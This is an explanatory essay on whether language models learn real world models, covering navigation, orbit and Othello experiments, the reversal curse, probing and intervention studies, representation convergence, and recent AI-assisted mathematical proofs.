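The first test used pairs of routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. Any legal continuation of one route is also legal for the other, so a model that tracks location correctly should accept the same continuations for both. A perfect model would score 1. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and even the one trained on random walks scored only 0.50.

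The second test forced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. At a probability of 1%, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so only about a third of routes would have included a detour. A single detour therefore seems to have usually been enough to make a route invalid.

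Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-wandering model's directions. Some streets on it were labelled north-west but ran east, and others could only have existed as flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors did not seem to explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct directions as often as the model made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

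However, a model can represent the map well and still fail to track the taxi's location on it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the random-wandering model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90% accuracy, when the taxi was there. They then tested whether the model used this information. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they altered the activity to represent a different intersection, which was also one move away but needed a different turn. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the correct turn for the new intersection. When they inserted a random intersection instead, it did so in 8%.

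Most of the errors occurred on long rides that were still far from their destination, which was very rare in training. On these rides, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and the model confused that intersection with another. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

The impossible map, the most striking result of the 2024 study, is therefore misleading about the model that produced it. The other two models are better examples of surface-level knowledge. They gave nearly perfect directions, but Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read few of the intersections from the models' activity.

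| Training routes | Valid routes without detours | With a 1% chance of a detour at each move | With a 50% chance | Intersections readable from the model's activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest after random changes to street lengths | 96% | 52% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 97% | 99.6% |

A driver who always takes the best route never finds out where many of the other turnings lead, but one who wanders does. The wandering model also had far more data, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-route model. The model in the middle row had 31 million routes and was as large as the wandering model, but it did no better than the shortest-route model, so variety probably mattered more than quantity. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello, where models trained on random games learned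 more about the board than models trained on championship games.

### Planetary orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their paths. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation later explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

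Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and used them to train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction captures, so its maximum is 1.

According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

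*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the trained model some true forces as examples and had it predict others. If its knowledge of orbits was organised by Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the forces, and the predictions were poor.

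They then trained the model on forces from 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

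The comparison was not quite fair, because the orbit model had to predict a force that depends on the planet's mass, which its data barely determined, while the comparison model received the masses directly. A light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its own mass, since a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is proportionally harder to move. This may explain some of the strange formulas. It is a less convincing explanation for the failure in our own solar system, where the model could in principle have learned from the examples how each planet's mass affects the force.

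The model also had trouble with distance for a simpler reason, which Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton*. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to show which tokens stood for neighbouring positions, so it had to learn the layout of space from scratch and did so only roughly.

Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They added small random errors to the past positions during training to make the model more robust to its own errors, and left the planet's mass out of the problem. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, its internal activity represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) but the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and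 the ellipse less precisely.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. The researchers knew this when they restricted the model to two positions, so the model did not learn Newton's method unaided. The version with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately. Training that rewards only accurate prediction does not inherently favour Newton's method over Kepler's, and in this case it slightly favoured Kepler's.

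### Working out one step from another

In the taxi study, the model that learned the most was also trained on different data. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) kept the data the same and changed only how much of it the model had access to for each prediction.

Their simplest world has four states, numbered 0 to 3 and arranged in a circle, like the four directions a person can face when making quarter turns. The move L goes down by one, and from 0 to 3. The move R goes the other way. Suppose a model has seen L lead from 2 to 1 but has never seen where R leads from 1. The answer still follows:

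1. L leads from 2 to 1.
2. L followed by R always leads back to the start.
3. So R leads from 1 to 2.

The model isn't given the second step and has to learn it from other starting points, such as 3, where L leads to 2 and R leads back to 3.

The main experiments used worlds with 1,024 states and moves that connected them at random, so a state's number did not help predict where a move would lead. Detkov and Thomson held back 10% of the results of one move, all of which could be deduced from the rest of the data and the rule. They then trained models in one of two ways on two-move paths such as 2, L, 1, L, 0.

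In ordinary next-state training, the model sees "2, L, 1, L" and has to predict the final 0. In what Detkov and Thomson call compositional training, the 1 is left out of the input, so the model has to predict the 0 from "2, L, L". In both kinds of training, the model also has to predict the 1 after the first move. The test after training involves a single move, so neither kind of model has to combine moves to pass.

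Both kinds of model learned the moves they were trained on, but next-state models got under 1% of the held-back moves right, while compositional models averaged 96%. These figures cover three kinds of rule: two moves cancel out, two moves can come in either order, or one move equals two others in succession. The pattern was the same in four types of neural network. For the rule that two moves cancel out, neither making the next-state model 17 times larger nor training it longer helped. Of the next-state models' wrong answers, 64% were the place where a different move led, as if left and right were the same move.

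Detkov and Thomson explain the difference with a simplified model. It represents each state *s* as a list of numbers, *x*ₛ, and each move as a matrix that turns one list into another. After the move L from state 2, the model holds the list *M*<sub>L</sub>*x*₂. Next-state training only requires that the output stage can decode this list as "1". The list can differ from *x*₁ because the model will receive 1 as a new input before the next move.

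When the 1 is hidden, the model has to make its second move from *M*<sub>L</sub>*x*₂. This encourages it to make *M*<sub>L</sub>*x*₂ equal to *x*₁, so that the same list represents state 1 however the model got there. If this holds for enough of the moves it has seen, L followed by R has to leave every list unchanged. Then

*M*<sub>R</sub>*x*₁ = *M*<sub>R</sub>*M*<sub>L</sub>*x*₂ = *x*₂

which is the fact that the researchers held back.

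### The same family facts in two phrasings

To test whether this carries over to language, Detkov and Thomson took Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights and trained them further on invented encyclopedia articles about up to 4,086 people. The family trees came from a public database, but the people were given new names. In one version, an article might say that "Charity Hopkins's mother was Sophie Lane, whose father was Andrew Ling". In the other, it said that her "mother's father was Andrew Ling". The researchers then asked the models who her maternal grandfather was.

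Models trained on either version correctly answered 84% to 99% of the questions whose answers they had seen during training. On the new questions, models trained on the first version scored about 0%, and those trained on the second averaged 81%. A person who read either sentence could answer the question.

This result is less impressive than the one with numbered states, because the second phrasing nearly states the answer. The model only has to know that a mother's father is a maternal grandfather, which it had surely learned already. In the first phrasing, it can predict "Andrew Ling" from "Sophie Lane, whose father was" alone, so it may never connect him with Charity. Detkov and Thomson tested for this kind of shortcut in the numbered worlds by removing every path that led to a held-back answer. Compositional models then scored 50% instead of 92%, and next-state models still scored 0%.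 They do not report the same check for the articles.

Smaller language models did not learn from either phrasing that if Bram is Dana's parent, then Dana is Bram's child. Parents in the database had 2.5 children on average, so going from a child to a parent and back often leads to a sibling. In an artificial family tree where everyone had one child, a compositional model got 99% of such cases right. When each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, its score fell to 63%. This limitation is serious because most rules about everyday things have exceptions.

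### Conclusions that take more than one round

Some facts follow only from other facts that the model also has to work out. Suppose that the moves F and R lead to the same place in either order, and that F leads from 1 to 0, R from 0 to 2, and R from 1 to 3. F then R leads from 1 to 2, so R then F must too, which means that F leads from 3 to 2. Inferring this takes one round of inference, and a fact that can only be inferred from it would take two.

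Compositional models trained on two-move paths got 95% of one-round facts right, 49% of two-round facts, 15% of three-round facts and 5% of four-round facts. Beyond four rounds, they did no better than chance. Training on three-move paths raised accuracy on two-round facts by 43 percentage points. So hiding the intermediate states helped models apply a rule, but their accuracy fell quickly as more conclusions depended on earlier ones.

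### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of this kind in language models is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues described and named in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order. The model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but almost never when they put the name first. In the latter case, it did not give the right name a higher probability than a random one.

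The reversal curse affects facts that a model has to recall from training. Berglund and colleagues found that if the fact is in the prompt, a model can easily answer the question in either direction. Some sentences also have no valid reversal, since a bird need not be a sparrow even though every sparrow is a bird. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the curse in terms of a relation and its proper inverse, such as "composed" and "was composed by".

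The reversal curse also seemed to affect real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. Many people are also slower to recall a fact in reverse. Someone who instantly knows which letter follows Q may have to recite part of the alphabet to find the letter before it.

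Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse would persist even if developers trained a model on the whole internet, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. They had more success training models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact.

Another remedy is to hide parts of a sentence and have the model fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this with invented celebrities. The method raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45% in a version of Google's Gemma 3. BERT, an older model that learns by filling gaps, reached 86%. Accuracy went back to zero if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

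The models' internal representations of the two directions of a fact were still far apart, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found no sign of a simple operation that turned one into the other. The training corrected the models' answers, but the models seem to have stored the fact twice rather than as a single piece of knowledge that worked in both directions. The researchers acknowledge that their methods could have missed a more complicated link.

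Leading models still do worse on reversed questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But without writing out intermediate steps, they failed to answer consistently on 25% to 33% of the facts when the wording or direction of the question changed. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones, except in multiple-choice form, where the models recognised the answer just as well. So the models had often learned something about the reversed fact but could not produce it when asked.

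Letting models write out intermediate steps recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not otherwise recall reliably. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to search its memory this way. On questions that required combining two facts, it did about as well as when it had all the training documents in its prompt. On pure reversals it did much worse, though still well above chance. It had to generate possible names and check each one in the direction it had learned, like reciting the alphabet to find the letter before Q. It often made mistakes when checking.

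### How far these results apply to text

These experiments suggest that text isn't to blame for everything that models trained on it fail to grasp. In the numbered worlds, models trained on the same paths got either almost none or nearly all of the held-back facts right, depending on what the training hid. Models trained on pictures had a similar weakness. Detkov and Thomson trained models on views from inside 12 scanned homes and tested whether they could work out the results of unseen movements. Next-state models scored 13% and compositional ones 66%, so training on pictures doesn't guarantee that a model will learn how space fits together.

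The article experiment also gives little support to the strong claim about text, because the better version was still text, but it fits the weak claim well. Ordinary biographies rarely name someone's maternal grandfather if they have already named the mother and, elsewhere, her father. A person can combine those two facts, but a model trained to predict the next word may need the relationship to be written out.

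The results are harder to interpret for the largest models. Most of the models in the numbered worlds had fewer than 10 million weights, and the largest taxi model had 1.5 billion. Leading models are far larger, their training text states many facts in several ways, and they go through reinforcement learning afterwards. Some weaknesses of small models disappear with size. For example, larger text-only models learned the usual colours of objects. The reversal curse, however, has so far only shrunk. Only tests on the large models can show whether the weaknesses found in these experiments will disappear or just shrink. The hopeful results may not carry over either, because compositional training did much worse once families had more than one child.

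The orbit model was also trained only on coordinates, a disadvantage that no large language model shares. A language model's training text can include Newton's law in thousands of textbooks, along with worked examples of how to use it. The orbit experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether text can teach a law that people have already written down. They are more relevant to whether a model could find a law that nobody has stated yet.

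## Studies of the concepts inside the models

Different kinds of knowledge can produce the same answers, as the taxi models' nearly perfect routes showed. Researchers can narrow down which kind a model has by recording its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer for each token, and testing what information those numbers contain.

### Reading a fact and changing it

The usual tool is a probe. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activity registers that a sentence is about boiling. They run thousands of sentences through the model, some about boiling and some not, and record the list of numbers **x** after each one. They then train the probe to find a weight for each number, so that it can score new sentences with

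score = **w** · **x** + *b*

and answer "boiling" if the score is above zero. This kind of probe is called linear because it can only look for a single direction in the space of possible activity.

If the probe works on new sentences, the model's activity contains the information, but perhaps only because the input did. For example, a record of which words had appeared would be enough to identify the topic of a sentence containing "kettle" and "steam". A more powerful probe might also compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activity. And even if the model did compute the fact, it may not use it.

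Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, deals with the first of these problems by comparing each probe with a floor, the score that one can reach from simple features of the input:

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) ÷ (best possible score − floor)

An earlier study used probes to read the coordinates of places from the activity of Meta's Llama 2 as it processed their names. Garg found that fragments of the names' spelling alone predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.61. The published probes still explained 63% to 77% of the remaining variance, so the model's activity held information about location beyond the spelling. But for places within New York City, spelling alone scored 0.33 and the published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, which is no evidence that the model has a map of the city.

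In the hardest comparison, probes for whether a statement is true were trained on statements about which number is larger and tested on statements about Spanish translations. They were 97% accurate, while a classifier given only the wording scored 49%.

A score well above the floor doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers alter the model's internal activity to represent a different fact, as in the taxi study, and check whether the output changes to match.

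### The Othello experiment

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore records where the discs are but not their current colours.

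The researchers trained a small transformer on 20 million random games, written as lists of squares such as "E3, D3, C5". Each of the 60 squares was an arbitrary token, and nothing in the data indicated that there was a board. The model's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%.

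Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got more than 20% of the squares wrong. A more flexible, nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe's flexibility alone doesn't explain the low error rate.

Li and colleagues then adjusted the activity until the probe's output for one disc switched to the other colour. The model's predictions now averaged 0.12 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game could reach, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised games.

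The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect a disc's colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction stands for black. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding the right direction to the model's activity was enough to change a disc in its representation.

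Garg's baseline supports this reading. A classifier that used who had placed each disc but ignored all the changes of colour classified 80% of the squares correctly. A linear probe for black and white did worse (74%), while the probe for "mine" and "yours" did much better than the baseline. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they all learned similar features of the board.

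### Many local rules

A person would work out the position by replaying the game one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that the model can't do this, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites a finding that even a model with one layer represents the board linearly, though less strongly than deeper models do.

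Later work suggests that the model relies on many local rules at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes several that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. One updates particular squares only when someone has just played A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the model detect patterns that make a move legal. "Clock neurons" track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage. By contrast, someone who understands how capture works needs only one rule for the whole board.

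The model may also take shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board was complete. Yet altering that representation still changed the model's moves late in the game.

The model builds its representation of the board largely through these local rules, and the interventions show that the representation guides its moves, although critics sometimes treat the rules as evidence that it has no such representation. The rules do weaken the case that the model's knowledge is deep in one sense. The model can clearly use its knowledge in new games, but there is much less reason to think that this knowledge is organised by the underlying rule.

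Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because the moves completely determine the board. Ordinary text rarely settles so much about what it describes.

### Colour and direction words

Early work on models of ordinary text was about colour. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used data from 51 people who had named 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common colour words, they averaged the positions of its samples in a space where distance reflects how different two colours look. They checked whether words that were close together in this space also had similar representations in BERT and two similar text-only models.

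The researchers used Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on (1 + τ)/2 of all comparisons. The best layer of each model reached a τ between 0.25 and 0.33, so the model and human vision agreed about which of two pairs of colours was more alike roughly 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

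The match was real but modest, and much of it came from simple patterns in the text. Counts of the words that appear near each colour word reached 0.17, and fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, reached 0.23.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick asked in 2022 whether a few examples could connect such a structure to something new. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes their experiments. In one, Patel and Pavlick drew small grids out of text characters and showed a model how a few direction words, such as "left" or "north", matched positions on the grid. The model could then apply other direction words to new grids.

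In the colour version, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that screens use for red, green and blue light. GPT-3 then had to match names and codes from another part of the spectrum. It might have memorised the standard codes from web pages. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that, to rule this out, Patel and Pavlick also changed all the codes systematically, so that each colour had the wrong code but the relations between colours stayed the same. GPT-3 did equally well, but it was far from reliable, with the right answer among its top three 36% of the time.

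GPT-3 resembled Michael's octopus in needing only a few examples, but it never came ashore, because RGB codes are also text.

### Three levels of understanding

The models in the colour studies are very old. Beckmann and Queloz draw on more recent work, some of it on much larger models, to argue that language models can have three kinds of understanding. They hold that understanding something means grasping how things are connected.

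The most basic kind, conceptual understanding, connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature, a direction in the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Activity along it rose when the input mentioned the bridge in various languages or showed a picture of it, and only that bridge produced the strongest activity. When the researchers forced the activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers later found a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions of eyes, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes. Claude 3 Sonnet was trained on images as well as text, so its features don't show what text alone can teach.

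At the second level, understanding the state of the world, a model connects concepts into facts. For example, it might link the bridge to San Francisco or keep track of an Othello board as it changes.

Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. A good example is a tiny transformer that Nanda and others trained only on sums that wrap round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The model first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums, but after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

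The researchers found that the model had come to treat numbers as positions on circles. To add *a* and *b*, it gave each possible answer *c* a score that was roughly

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

where the sum is over five different values of *k*. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. If *k* were only 1, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as 13. Larger values of *k* separate neighbouring numbers better but also give high scores to some wrong answers further away. Only the right answer scores the maximum for every *k*.

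This is strong evidence that the model's knowledge is organised by a rule, because the mechanism gives the right answer for sums that were not in its training data. But the model was trained only on this task, and it learned the rule only when training also penalised large weights. Claude 3.5, which had to learn many other tasks, adds 36 and 59 less elegantly. One mechanism estimates that the total is about 92, while others work out that its last digit is 5 and its last two digits are 95.

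### Simple and sophisticated mechanisms together

Critics such as Melanie Mitchell have argued that language models are collections of heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but don't capture the underlying principle. Beckmann and Queloz agree that heuristics are widespread in models, but think models contain other mechanisms too. They describe a model's many parallel mechanisms as a "motley mix" that ranges from memorised passages to general rules.

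A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues supports this description. They distinguished weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second group made a model much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning. If the model had relied only on memorised text and narrow tricks, its reasoning should have declined too.

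As with balancing brackets, however, sound mechanisms do not always determine the model's answer. In work on logical arguments, mechanisms that responded to an argument's content could outweigh one that correctly followed its form. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if the argument's conclusion was that some apples are institutions. People also tend to reject valid arguments with absurd conclusions, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people are better at overriding such habits and looking for a simpler principle. They conclude that even a long record of correct answers is a poor guide to which mechanisms produced them.

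It can also be hard to separate one concept from another. A model seems to store far more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, so a single neuron may contribute to hundreds of features. Researchers separate them with a second network called a sparse autoencoder, which they used to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But the method is disputed, and a 2025 study reported that it can find interpretable features even in a transformer with random weights. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that the model has the concept until someone alters the feature and the output changes as expected.

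### Do text and image models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, pictures and text are both projections of the same world, so a good enough model of either will recover the world's structure. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models matched larger vision models more closely.

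Researchers can't compare two models' internal numbers directly, because each model has its own coordinates. They can instead compare which items each model represents as similar. Suppose a vision model processes 1,000 photographs and a language model processes their captions. For each photograph, researchers list its ten nearest neighbours, which are the other photographs that the vision model represents most similarly. They then do the same for the captions with the language model. If a beach scene and its caption have three neighbours in common, the pair scores 0.3, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The models' similarity is the average score over all the pairs. Another measure, called CKA, compares the full tables of similarities and gives 1 if they are proportional.

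Several recent papers question what such scores show. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that some of the apparent convergence may be spurious correlation. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) argues that the measures are coarse and don't show where the match fails, for instance between captions with the same general meaning but different details.

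*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another and found that untrained models were more alike (a CKA similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). A high score can therefore come from a shared design rather than from knowledge of the world. The trained models were also most alike in how they processed the input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Shared design is a weaker objection to the match between text and image models, because it wouldn't by itself lead two models to group photographs and captions in the same way.

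In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found, for each word, the direction in a language model's activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation to line up these directions with those of Qwen3-VL, a model that describes pictures, and tested the rotation on words they had not used to fit it.

One test used a picture of two dogs side by side. The researchers took the difference between a language model's directions for "elephant" and "dog", rotated it and added it to Qwen3-VL's activity for one half of the picture. Qwen3-VL then identified the dog in that half as an elephant. The swap worked 92% of the time across many pairs of objects and four language models, three of them text-only, and it affected only the chosen half.

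Qwen3-VL's training had also included text, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. Adding a direction from a language model multiplied the odds of the intended category by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, which suggests that the language model's direction mostly carried information about the general kind of thing.

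Language also influenced these classifiers indirectly, because people had sorted their training photographs into 1,000 named categories. The classifiers never processed the names, but the human concepts behind the categories shaped what they learned. Vision models trained without such labels did not align with language models in this way, although their ordinary activity was somewhat similar. Some of the convergence may therefore reflect how people divide up the world, which both text and labels record.

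### Shared structure and experience

Evidence from inside the models mainly concerns whether their knowledge is organised by relations and rules, and interventions show that a model uses some of that organisation. Neither shows that the knowledge is tied to experience. In Patel and Pavlick's study, the relations between the colours were the same with the altered codes as with the right ones, so those relations don't determine what any of the colours looks like. People blind from birth can know many of the same relations without having seen any colour.

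## The record of deployed systems in mathematics, science and physical work

Most of the models that researchers have examined internally are small or several years old. Much newer systems have proved theorems that people had failed to prove for years or decades. No training text could have contained those proofs, so finding them tests whether a model can use what it has learned in a new case.

### Three proofs from November 2026

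The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it in terms of chance. Suppose that each whole number *x* above 1 had a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime. There would then be about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. The hypothesis says that the error always stays close to the size one would expect from chance. In one standard version, for every *n* from 2,657 upwards,

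|P(*n*) − E(*n*)| < √*n* · ln *n* / 8π

where P(*n*) is the number of primes up to *n* and E(*n*) is a smoothed form of the estimate. For a million, the right side is about 550.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its main library certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

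Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP found by an internal research version of Claude, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026). The theorem is about a quantity called the permanent. To calculate the permanent of a square table of numbers, you pick one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply them, and add up the products from every possible way of picking. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, uses a table with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. Its six products are 45, 48, 72, 84, 96 and 105, so the permanent is 450. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them, which here gives 45 − 48 − 72 + 84 + 96 − 105 = 0.

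A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 quintillion such products. There is a shortcut for the determinant that avoids listing them. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only addition and multiplication. For a large *n*-by-*n* table, the number of operations must be at least about

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3))

where *c* is a fixed positive number. A practical shortcut would need at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The exponent on the right keeps growing as the table does, so it eventually passes any fixed power. A computer can do other things besides adding and multiplying, which is why the theorem doesn't settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP.

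Earlier in the month, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain on data without special structure. Human experts have worked through that proof and understood it, as Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

### Whether the proofs contained new ideas

Mathematicians' assessments so far suggest that the models mostly combined known ideas, sometimes in ways that surprised the experts. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected even this version to require new concepts, but the proof used none. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof drew on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis.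 What Happens Now?* (2026). Quanta Magazine also described an OpenAI model's answer in May to a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946 as innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

The proof of the full hypothesis is harder to assess. Its overall logic is fairly simple, as *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains. If the hypothesis were false, certain weighted sums over primes would have to exceed a limit somewhere. The difficult part of the proof shows that the sums stay below that limit.

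Alpöge traces the argument to Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. If each of *N* solutions is a zero repeated *M* times, then *N* is at most *d*/*M*, so more repeats give a tighter limit. Mathematicians detect the repeats by differentiating, but there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number.

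Alpöge had found a toy problem in which two different ideas, one of them new, worked together. He guided Claude to a similar setting for the primes, where they replaced Stepanov's repeats with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed using √*X* lifts for a sum over numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would use a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof.

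The rest of the proof relies on an enormous amount of existing work. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) thought on a first look that it drew on the full power of modern research in two large areas of number theory. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that nobody had yet drawn any general lessons from it.

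A fuller verdict has to wait until people understand the argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that still depends on thirteen unproved statements. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that leaves out the proof of a central estimate.

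Even if all the ingredients turn out to have been known, the result would be evidence that the system's grasp of the mathematics is more than surface-level, because nobody had said that they could be combined.

### What a correct proof shows about the model

A model can answer an exam question correctly for the wrong reason, but this is much harder with a formal proof, because a proof consists of its reasoning, and a chain of symbols that merely resembled one would fail the check. Some models defined rhyme schemes and then broke them. A model that could similarly define a theta lift but not use one would have made little progress.

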